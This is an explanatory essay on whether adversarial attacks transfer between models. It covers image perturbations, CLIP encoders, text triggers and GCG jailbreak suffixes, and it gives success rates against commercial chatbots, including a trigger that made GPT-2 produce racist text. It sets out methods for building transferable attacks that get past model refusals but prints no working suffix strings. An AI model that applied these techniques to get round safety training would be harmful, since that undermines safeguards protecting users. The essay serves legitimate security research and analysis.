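# Adversarial Attacks That Transfer Between Models, and Whether Different Minds Share Exploitable Weaknesses

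## What would it mean for different minds to share an exploit?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the example of a photograph of a pig. Adding a pattern of noise too faint for a person to notice makes an image classifier label the pig an airliner. According to NIST (2025), a guide from the US standards agency, researchers were attacking spam filters this way by 2004, and two groups independently found an effective method for neural networks in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an earlier finding that the same altered input often fools several models, even when they differ in design or learned from different parts of the data.

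That finding raises a question that reaches beyond computer security. If separately trained models fall for the same trick, perhaps minds that formed in similar ways tend to have the same weak points, and perhaps this goes for people too, or for reasoners more capable than people. A "mind" in this question is anything that takes in inputs and produces outputs or beliefs, with no suggestion that an image classifier is conscious. An exploit is an input that changes a mind's output or belief by a route unrelated to whether the result is correct. (A good argument changes beliefs as well, but by a route that does depend on whether the conclusion is right.)

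### How an attack works

A trained model is a function. Numbers go in, such as the brightness values of an image, and numbers come out, such as a score for each possible label. In between sit the parameters, often millions of them or more, which training adjusts step by step until the outputs are mostly right on a large set of examples. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label, training looks for

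$$\min_\theta \; \text{loss}(\theta, x, y),$$

where the loss measures how wrong the output is, averaged in practice over all the examples. Mądry and colleagues present an attack as the same problem turned around. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and searches over the input:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

The change $\delta$ is called the perturbation, and $\Delta$ is the set of perturbations the attacker is willing to make, typically those that change each pixel value by at most a small amount $\epsilon$.

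To solve this, the attacker has to know whether to raise or lower each pixel value. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value. The sign of an entry shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss, and its size shows how steeply. The fast method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

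Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the attack can work without visibly changing any single pixel because many small changes add up. Take a model that multiplies each of its $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$, the attack shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays fixed. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so the attack moves the total by about 10.5. Random noise of the same strength typically moves it by less than 0.03, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. A perturbation with $\epsilon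 = 0.007$ did change the label that GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and see the outputs, which may be confidence scores or just a label, and has to find the right direction by trial and error. Even so, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

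An attacker can also develop an attack on a model without querying it. They train or download another model, use full access to that model to build the attack, and then try it on the real target. If the attack works even though it used no information about the target, the two models must have something in common. Experiments of this kind are therefore the main evidence on whether different minds share exploits.

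### "Universal" means across inputs

The vocabulary of the field is a trap for anyone who comes to it with this question. When Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced that term, they meant one fixed change $v$, small enough to be nearly invisible, that alters the label on most images:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \geq 1 - \delta,$$

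where $\delta$ is now the share of images on which the change may fail. The probability runs over images $x$. There is only one classifier $\hat{k}$ in the formula. The same perturbations turned out to work fairly well on other networks, but that was a separate finding, for which they needed a separate phrase, "doubly universal".

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Here too, a jailbreak is called universal if it works over a range of such requests, even if it fails completely on other models.

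An attack is transferable if it works on a model other than the one it was built on. The attacker builds it on the source model and tries it on the target model (much of the literature says "surrogate" and "victim"). The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended failure. Transfer is a matter of degree, and it depends on the attack as well as on the two models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that a basic step-by-step gradient attack fooled its source, a network called ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images. The same altered images fooled VGG-16, an older network of broadly similar type, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time. A more elaborate attack from the same source, under the same limit on the size of the change, fooled the transformer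 on 46.3% of images. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect a poor attack method rather than the absence of a shared weakness.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Minds share exploits" could mean any of the following.

1. Every mind has some exploit, possibly a different one for each mind.
2. One exploit works on one particular mind in most contexts.
3. One exploit works on many minds in a given population, such as image classifiers that learned from the same photographs.
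4. One exploit works on every possible mind.

Even if every mind has an exploit, it doesn't follow that a single exploit works on every mind, just as each lock having a key doesn't mean that one key opens all locks. The word "universal" makes this mistake easier to make.

Experiments provide the most evidence about particular models. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. This is repeated evidence that an exploit can work on one mind in most contexts, and some evidence that every mind has an exploit, but it doesn't show whether the jailbreaks were the same. Later evidence is more mixed. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* that they had found universal jailbreaks for two of four leading models and none for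 the other two. They rightly say this does not guarantee that those two are secure, since a failed search covers only the attacks someone tried. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning methods lack the kind of security proof that exists for some cryptography.

Whether one exploit works across a population is the simplest of the four to test. Researchers can build an attack on some models, run it on the rest, and count how often it succeeds. The result is a rate for that population. *Contract And Conquer* (2026), a paper on attacks that come with a proof, points out that transfer attacks aren't guaranteed to succeed on any given target, which it considers a serious drawback for testing models reliably. For the question about minds, this means that even a very high transfer rate leaves room for exceptions.

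No experiment can establish that one exploit works on every possible mind, because experimenters can only test minds that exist. Those are a small and peculiar sample, made up of networks that people trained by similar methods on human-made material, people themselves, and some other animals. Taken literally, the claim is probably false, because any mind that falls for an exploit could be given a rule that makes it return the correct answer whenever that input appears. The patched mind would be immune to that exploit, though surely not to others. It would be reasonable to exclude patched minds and consider only those that learned what they know, since these are arguably the interesting ones. The claim would then cover a very large population instead of every possible mind, and researchers would still have to generalize from the members they had tested to all the rest.

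*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, makes the usual inference that highly transferable attacks exploit fundamental vulnerabilities instead of weaknesses specific to one model. It is fair to conclude that the weaknesses aren't specific to one model, but "fundamental" leaves open what they are fundamental to. Goodfellow and colleagues also used the word, referring to blind spots in "our training algorithms". They noted that a large enough network can in principle represent a function that resists these perturbations, so the problem may lie in the functions that training tends to find.

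### Where a shared weakness could come from

How far the results generalize beyond the models tested depends on what makes a weakness shared. At least five answers are possible, and they overlap.

- **Similar data.** Models that learn from the same photographs or the same text may pick up the same patterns, including ones that predict the right answer in ordinary data and that a tiny change can reverse. If this is the main cause, models that learned from unrelated data should share much less. The early observation that attacks cross between models trained on different subsets doesn't count heavily against it, because two halves of one dataset contain the same sorts of patterns.
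- **The same task.** NIST relays the suggestion that models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between categories. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give the limiting case: if two networks compute exactly the same function, every attack on the input of one works on the other, however differently they are arranged inside. Two minds could then share exploits because they both got good at the same thing.
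- **Similar design.** The gap between VGG-16 and the vision transformer in the benchmark above is what this hypothesis predicts. It is also what one would see if transformers were simply harder to fool from any source, so the comparison can't settle the matter alone.
- **Common lineage.** Models inherit from one another: starting weights, training outputs, whole components. When Gupta and colleagues built text attacks on pairs of models that handle both images and text, they saw some indication of stronger transfer to models with the same underlying language model, and little sign that sharing the image-processing part mattered. If lineage explains most transfer, the lesson for unrelated minds is slight.
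- **General geometry.** The $\epsilon m n$ argument applies to anything that responds roughly linearly to a great many inputs, whatever it learned and whoever built it. This hypothesis has the widest reach. By itself, however, it only explains why each model has a weakness. An attack fitted to one set of weights does almost nothing, on average, to a model whose weights are unrelated, because the pushes cancel just as random noise does. To get a *shared* exploit the weights have to resemble each other, and something else on this list has to explain why they do.

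### Why it matters whether minds fail together

People often treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right. A second doctor confirms a diagnosis, or a company has several AI models check a piece of work and accepts the majority view. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the mathematical case for this in 1785. He showed that if each voter is right more often than not, and voters err independently, then adding voters pushes the chance of a correct majority towards certainty. The guarantee does not hold if voters tend to make the same mistakes.

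Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how badly it fails for language models that act as judges, choosing the better of two answers. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel carries about as much independent information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. For their ten judges, all fairly small open models, $\bar\rho$ was 0.21, and ten judges came to about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate and far less independent. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. With accuracies around 92% and independent errors, a majority of the three would have been right about 98% of the time; the actual figure was 93.3%. Some of this overlap could come from errors in the answer key, on which good judges would all count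 as wrong together. But an earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that more accurate models agree more in their mistakes.

A test of 15 models on Colombian law shows how shared errors can weaken majority voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Part of that gap comes from weaker models outvoting a stronger one. Still, at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, and the vote got many of those wrong.

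These are ordinary mistakes that happen without an attacker. Someone with a transferable exploit can create a question on which the judges fail together, rather than wait for one to come up. As the exploit approaches perfect transfer, $\bar\rho$ on the attacker's chosen inputs approaches 1, and the amount of evidence given by the formula approaches that of a single judge, no matter how many judges vote.

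## Can one small change fool many image classifiers?

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the first measurements of how often separately trained models fail on the same adversarial inputs. The researchers trained several small networks on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that made one network misclassify the digit, then gave the altered images to the other networks.

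Some of the attacks transferred between networks, but at uneven rates. Images altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled one with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while images altered to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Random noise stronger than either perturbation caused no errors in either network. However, one linear classifier, trained with deliberately extreme settings, misread 21% of the unaltered digits, so its error rates of 21% to 25% on most of the other networks' attacks are little evidence of transfer.

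In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images in half. They trained two networks with different layer widths on the first half, and a third, with the same layout as one of those two, on the second. Images altered to fool a network trained on one half caused errors in networks trained on the other half only 5% to 8% of the time, compared with about 2% for unaltered images. The typical change per pixel was about 0.06, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. When the researchers increased it to 0.1, the error rate rose to between 22% and 50%. Noise of the same strength caused errors on less than 3% of images.

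The decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible inputs where a model's label switches, can explain the jump. The smallest successful perturbation moves an image barely past the source model's boundary, so a target model whose boundary lies slightly further out still classifies it correctly. A stronger perturbation moves the image past both boundaries. With the stronger perturbation, the two networks trained on the same half of the images fooled each other at least 96% of the time despite their different widths, while the two with identical layouts but different halves did so 43% of the time in one direction and 27% in the other. For these small networks, the training images mattered more than the layout.

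### One perturbation for thousands of images

Each of those attacks took a fresh search for each image, whereas an attacker computes a universal perturbation $v$ only once. The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts with $v = 0$ and a set of photographs, and works through the photographs in turn:

1. Add the current $v$ to the next image $x_i$. If the label already changes, go on to the next image.
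2. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra change that carries the image over a decision boundary:
$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{k}(x_i + v + r) \neq \hat{k}(x_i).$$
3. Add $\Delta v_i$ to $v$.
4. Shrink the result to the allowed size. With a limit on each pixel value, this means cutting any entry that exceeds the limit back to the limit.
5. At the end of the set, count how many images change label. If there are too few, go through the set again.

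The passes have to be repeated because an addition that moves one image over a boundary can move another back, and because the shrinking removes part of each addition.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, using 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection with 1,000 categories. They tested the perturbations on 50,000 other photographs. Across six networks that were strong at the time, the share of photographs whose label changed ranged from 77.8% to 93.7%. Even a perturbation built from 500 photographs, fewer than one per category, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

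These rates need a small correction because they count every changed label as fooling, and some photographs had the wrong label to begin with. But random disturbance can't account for the rates. On a network called CaffeNet, the universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while a random one of the same overall length changed 10%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest change that would push each image across a network's decision boundary. Most of these changes lay close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the images have. Shifting new images in a random direction within a 100-dimensional version of that space changed nearly 38% of their labels. So the boundary has much the same orientation around many different photographs, and a change that fools the network on one tends to fool it on others.

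That explains why one perturbation can work on many images within a single network. The table below shows how well perturbations transfer to other networks. Each row gives the percentage of labels changed by a perturbation built on one network, first on that network and then on the other five.

| Built on | On itself | Average on the other five | Highest of the five | Lowest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
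| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 62.4 | 73.1 (VGG-19) | 55.8 (CaffeNet) |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 61.3 | 73.5 (VGG-16) | 53.6 (GoogLeNet) |
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 50.4 | 71.8 (CaffeNet) | 42.1 (VGG-16 and VGG-19) |
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 49.9 | 74.0 (VGG-F) | 39.9 (VGG-16 and VGG-19) |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 47.1 | 50.5 (GoogLeNet) | 45.5 (VGG-19) |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 42.9 | 46.2 (VGG-F) | 39.2 (VGG-16) |

One fixed pattern, built on VGG-19 alone, changed 77.8% of the labels that VGG-19 gave. The same pattern changed 73.5% of labels on VGG-16, a closely related network, 64.0% on VGG-F, 58.0% on ResNet-152, 57.2% on CaffeNet and 53.6% on GoogLeNet. Across all 30 pairings of source and target, the figure was at least 39%. This is good evidence that one exploit can work on many members of a population of convolutional networks (networks that slide small filters across the image) that all learned from ImageNet.

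More than one perturbation can fool the same classifier. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the photographs and ran the method again, they got perturbations that pointed in nearly unrelated directions and met the same requirements. They also tried to make VGG-F more resistant by training it further on perturbed images. The share of labels changed by a newly built perturbation fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, but after a second round of this training it was 80.0%.

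### Any error, or a chosen one

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning they succeed if they change the model's label or produce any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks have proved much harder to transfer.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested untargeted and targeted attacks on five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. Untargeted attacks built on one network fooled each of the others on 61% to 95% of the photographs. Targeted attacks produced the chosen label on every photograph for the source network, but on 0% to 4% of them for the other networks. The perturbations were fairly large in both cases, typically changing each pixel value by about 23 out of 255. Much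 smaller perturbations still fooled the source network but transferred poorly.

Untargeted transfer shows that two models are fragile around the same inputs, but they may still give different wrong answers, which someone comparing them would notice. Targeted transfer makes both models give the same wrong answer, chosen by the attacker, so a majority vote can't catch it.

Liu and colleagues partly solved this problem. They searched for a perturbation that raised the chosen label's average score across four networks, instead of its score on just one, and then tested it on a fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen label to 38% to 46% of photographs when it was one of three ResNets, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. When a ResNet was the fifth network, the other two ResNets were among the four attacked, so some of the success probably reflects their similar architectures.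 VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no such close relatives in the set.

They also sent the images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they knew nothing about. Of the targeted images built using four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the true content, and 18% received labels close to the target label. When the images were built using only VGG-16, those figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged closeness by eye because Clarifai used a different set of labels.

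Targeted attacks now transfer much better, after a decade of work on attack methods. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which allows changes of up to 16 out of 255, the best targeted method built on a single ResNet-50 produced the chosen label on 80.5% of images for VGG-16 and 41.5% for a vision transformer. The near-zero rates of 2016 were therefore due more to the attacks used then than to how little the models had in common. Defences held up better against targeted attacks. The same method succeeded on under 3% of images for four of the five defended systems, but on 86.8% for the fifth.

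### How large is the shared weak spot?

Two models could share a single narrow flaw or a broad region of failure. To find out which, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the independent directions that lead from an image to an error in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They used directions at right angles to one another, so that none is a combination of the others.

The count rests on a short piece of geometry. Any direction that leans towards the gradient raises the loss, though by less than the gradient itself. Suppose the attack succeeds as long as it achieves a fraction $\alpha$ of what a full-sized step along the gradient would achieve. Then the largest number of directions at right angles that are all good enough is

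$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \tfrac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor, d\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of input values. If a fifth of the full effect is enough, there are 25 such directions. An attack with plenty of force to spare thus has many routes to success, and the formula also gives a recipe for constructing them.

Tramèr and colleagues tested two fully connected digit networks, the simplest kind, in which each unit takes input from all the units before it. They found about 44 directions per image that fooled the source network, and about 25 of these also fooled the target. Random blends of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. The region of shared failure was much narrower for a pair of convolutional networks, where about 15 directions fooled the source and only 2 of them transferred. These perturbations were large, roughly three times the minimum that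 Szegedy and colleagues needed on the same digits.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured distances to the boundaries. In the direction of an attack, a digit lay on average 1.64 units from the source network's boundary, and the two networks' boundaries were only 0.32 units apart. An attack 5 units long therefore crosses both boundaries. Adversarial training, in which developers add attacked images with their correct labels to the training set, widened the gap to 0.63 units, still far too small to stop such an attack.

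One of their attacks used no source model. They computed the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, then shifted each digit toward the other's average. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, which is worse than guessing, and a fully connected network's fell from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network did better, at 76%. People can still read the altered digits easily, although some show a faint trace of the other digit. An attacker can evidently derive an exploit from the statistics of the task alone, without examining the target model.

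Two models can both be accurate on a task, and both have adversarial examples, without sharing those examples. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also multiply pairs of pixel values. Both models initially told 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. The researchers then added a signal to two pixels at the centre of every image. The two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. Neither pixel is informative by itself, so the linear model could not use the signal and still relied on the digit's shape. The quadratic model could multiply the two values and identify the digit from the sign of the product.

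After training on the new images, both models were still easy to fool. The usual attack fooled only the linear model, and reversing the planted signal fooled only the quadratic one. Neither attack transferred, even though the models had learned the same task from the same images. The models had come to rely on different patterns, which bears on why attacks transfer at all. The example is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset behaves like this.

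An attacker had to add the two perturbations together to fool both models. This is a reason for caution about attacks built on many models, because a single pattern that fools them may exploit one weakness they share, or it may combine several exploits that each work on only some of the models.

### What happens with current vision models

The networks in these early experiments are long obsolete. Many current systems process images with an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for other components to use. CLIP, a common kind of encoder, learns by matching web images to their captions. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) built universal perturbations for CLIP encoders that change each pixel value by at most 12 out of 255. At each step, their method adjusts the pattern to fool a few encoders from a large pool, favouring those it currently fools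 least.

They tested the result on nine encoders outside the pool. They measured the relative loss of accuracy, so an encoder that goes from 80% correct to 40% has lost 50%. On ImageNet, a perturbation built on one encoder reduced the nine encoders' accuracy by an average of 31.2%. The loss was 56.0% with a pool of 16 encoders and 63.4% with 64. Across eight image collections, including traffic signs, food and cars, the single perturbation built on 64 encoders reduced accuracy by an average of 75.6%. Older universal perturbations made for ordinary classifiers reduced the same encoders' accuracy on ImageNet by at most 31%.

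This is the strongest recent evidence that one small change can fool many vision models, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about separate minds. Four of the nine test encoders were trained on image collections that had also been used to train encoders in the pool, so the test models were new but some of their training data was shared. Huang and colleagues also tried the pattern on four systems that describe images in words, where it lowered caption scores on one standard collection by between 28.6% and 64.1%. Those four systems contain only two different image encoders, so they are closer to two tests than to four. The pattern may also combine many separate exploits, although that combination would have to work on encoders that weren't used to build it.

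*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) found a similar result in medical imaging. It tested seven general-purpose models for images of tissue. One fixed pattern lowered classification accuracy by about 20% in all of them, and perturbations built on any one model transferred to all the others.

The most capable systems are closed, so attackers have to develop their attacks on public models and hope they transfer. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a targeted attack that uses a new perturbation for each image. It was tested on five models from three companies (three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash). On 1,000 image pairs per model, the attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, 21.5 percentage points more than the best earlier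 method.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used several public CLIP models to alter a picture of a woman so that its encoding matched that of a picture of a man. Given the original and the altered picture side by side, Claude Opus 4.6 answered that they showed two different people, and cited their apparent genders. The makers of closed models rarely publish how the vision component works. If it resembles CLIP, or was trained on much the same web images, then attacks of this sort are transferring between models that are more alike than the different company names suggest.

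A model's architecture still affects how well attacks transfer to it, at least for simpler attacks. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compared five ResNets and four vision transformers on small photographs. It used one ResNet to create a separate perturbation for each image, and these transferred much better to the other ResNets than to the transformers. But the gap shrinks as attacks improve. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the strongest attack built on ResNet-50 fooled the vision transformer on 90.6% of images, while the basic attack rarely fooled it. The strongest attack also fooled each of the other six undefended models on more than 95% of images.

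Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations built on convolutional encoders transferred poorly to transformers, while those built on transformers did work on convolutional encoders. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, reports a similar asymmetry among detectors built on three encoders, CLIP, Swin and DINOv2. Attacks transferred between CLIP and Swin detectors about 56% of the time. DINOv2 detectors largely resisted attacks built on the other two, yet attacks built on DINOv2 worked on CLIP 31% of the time and on Swin 28%. An input that fools two models is a shared exploit whichever model it was built on, so a low transfer rate in one direction may only mean that the attacker started from the less useful model.

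Adversarial training can make a model a better source of attacks that fool other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) applied the same adversarial training to 36 convolutional and transformer designs and found that attacks built on the adversarially trained models transferred significantly better than attacks built on ordinary ones. The training may remove the weaknesses specific to a model first, so that whatever still fools it is more likely to fool others. If so, defences may not eliminate the weaknesses that models share. The result doesn't show that adversarially trained models are themselves easier to fool.

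The clearest recent failure of transfer comes from self-driving software. *Off the Rails* (2026) built a universal perturbation on each of four driving planners, which turn camera images into a route for the car, and tried each perturbation on the other three. The perturbations transferred partially within one family of designs and hardly at all between different designs. All four planners do the same job, so sharing a task was not enough to give them a common weakness that this attack could find. However, each perturbation was built on only one model, and with CLIP, using many source models instead of one roughly doubled the damage.

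## Do adversarial strings of text work across language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can change a pixel's value by a tiny amount, but changing a word means replacing at least one whole token. A reader can see that change, and it may alter the meaning. Attacks on text therefore tend to add to the original words rather than change them. A trigger is a fixed piece of text that causes the same failure when added to many different inputs, roughly like a universal perturbation for images.

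The gradient still helps, because the model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before doing anything else with it. The loss does change smoothly with those numbers. Most points in the space of embeddings correspond to no token at all, but the gradient gives an estimate for the ones that do. If $e$ is the embedding of the current token and $e'$ that of a possible replacement, the swap changes the loss by about

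$$(e' - e)^\top \nabla_e \, \text{loss},$$

where the loss now measures how far the model is from producing the output that the attacker wants. The estimate is rough, since a swap is a jump and not a small step, so researchers use it only to narrow down the candidates and then check those on the model itself.

It is unclear how much the gradient helps. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared gradient-guided swaps with random ones in attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the guided version about 25%, so trial and error may account for most of the attacks' success.

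### Triggers that exploit the training data

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) ran the first broad test of triggers in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. In one task, called inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers used two models to choose a single word to put before the second sentence, and held back a third model that represented words differently. When the first sentence did imply the second, all three models normally got about 90% of cases right. With one of the five best trigger words added, each model's accuracy averaged less than 1%, including that of the third model, which had not been used to choose the words.

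Some of those words were negative ones, which arguably change the right answer, but others had nothing to do with the sentences and worked just as well. They worked because they appeared mostly in contradictory pairs in the dataset, so the models had learned to treat them as evidence of contradiction. Wallace and colleagues then chose words from the dataset's statistics alone, without using the gradient, and cut one model's accuracy on the same cases to below 4%. This matches what Tramèr and colleagues found with averaged images of digits, where the statistics of the task were enough to build an attack. All three inference models had learned from the same dataset, so their shared weakness came from a quirk of that dataset.

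Results were more mixed for question answering, in which a model picks out the answer to a question from a paragraph. Here the trigger contained a false answer, and the attack succeeded only if the model returned exactly that answer. Triggers built on one model worked on it for 32% to 48% of questions, depending on whether the question asked why, who, when or where. On three other models the rate ranged from 4% to 50% and averaged 18%. The source model was matching the type of answer to the question word and making little use of the rest of the question, so the triggers succeeded at least 96% of the time when the researchers cut every question down to that word.

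Wallace and colleagues also built a trigger that made GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, produce racist text. On the small version they attacked, 63% of 100 samples contained an explicitly racist statement. On a version three times as large, 58% did. But these are two sizes of one model, and the researchers noted that all their transfer attacks were between models trained on the same data.

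### Jailbreak suffixes on commercial chatbots

A jailbreak suffix is a trigger that an attacker adds after a harmful request to get the model to comply. Refusal is a convenient target for research because no suffix makes it right to comply with a harmful request, whereas in the inference task people can argue about whether an added word changed the right answer.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, looked for suffixes that make a model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, on the theory that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. They built two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, a small open chat model, and a third on those plus two sizes of another open model, Guanaco. Each suffix had to work for 25 harmful requests at once. They then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests and on commercial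 models they could only query. They counted an attempt as successful if the model made a reasonable effort to comply, which a person sometimes had to judge. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each approach worked.

| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 (Instant) | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix built on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
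| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

A string tuned on small models that anyone could download got models from three large companies to answer requests they would normally refuse, and it worked on requests that hadn't been used to build it. Success varied widely between models. The suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on nearly half of the requests to GPT-3.5 but on fewer than one in fifty to Claude 2. Zou and colleagues offer two partial explanations. Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which would make the attack more effective on OpenAI's models, and Claude's chat interface seemed to run a separate filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model.

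They also observed that the loss on the source models kept falling throughout the search for a suffix, while transfer to the commercial models rose during the first half and then declined. The later improvements evidently exploited peculiarities of the source models and weakened whatever made the suffix work on other models. A suffix that works perfectly on its source models may therefore be a poor test for shared weaknesses.

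### How to get a higher number

In the introduction to their paper, Zou and colleagues report success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together. For GPT-4 alone, they give two figures, 53.6% and 46.9%, and no single suffix in their table succeeded more than 34.5% of the time. The figures differ mostly because they allow the attacker different numbers of attempts.

The bottom row of the table counts a request as broken if any of four suffixes worked on it. PaLM 2 got extra chances, because its answers varied from one run to the next. The researchers collected eight responses to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. If a single response is harmful with probability $p$, and the responses are independent, the chance that at least one of eight is harmful is

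$$1 - (1-p)^8.$$

The 36.1% for PaLM 2 in the third row could therefore mean an average success rate as low as about 5% per response. People can also make further attempts by rewording requests that fail. One of the researchers spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5 and got nearly all of them to work.

Combining the results of four suffixes is reasonable for measuring security, since a real attacker can also try four suffixes, or forty. But testing whether models share an exploit requires the success rate of one fixed string on every target. The four suffixes may be separate exploits that each work on different models, and the combined result would be the same.

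Reporting only the best string causes a related problem. The table's second row gives the better of two suffixes for each model, so different columns may show results for different suffixes. In a more striking case, the abstract of *Universal Adversarial Triggers* reports that a trigger made a model give the attacker's answer to 72% of "why" questions. Plain transfer to that model succeeded 49.7% of the time. Wallace and colleagues reached the higher figure by deleting parts of the trigger, querying the target model after each deletion, and keeping the version that worked best. This used information from the target, so the gain over 49.7% isn't evidence of transfer.

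Measured success rates also depend on how responses are judged. A simple way to score thousands of responses is to count each one that doesn't open with a refusal as a success. But the search for a suffix optimizes that opening, and a model can begin agreeably and then produce something useless or harmless. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) scored the same responses by their openings and by asking GPT-4o to read them. (GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, is the search method of Zou and colleagues.) Scoring by openings gave much higher success rates on every model. However, *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on defending models against transferred suffixes, reports that its AI judge and the older keyword method gave comparable rates wherever it could compare them.

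AI judges also make mistakes. Hofer and colleagues could check theirs unusually well because they attacked agents that carry out tasks such as sending email, and a program could verify whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, never missed a real success, but when it reported one, it was right only 52% of the time for the small Qwen model and 29% for GPT-5. It scored the agent's first response, which may show an intention that the agent then fails to carry out. We would expect the lower figure for GPT-5 if real successes are rare, because even a modest number of false alarms then outweighs them. An inaccurate judge therefore distorts results most for the models that are hardest to attack, where a reported success rate of a few percent may be mostly error.

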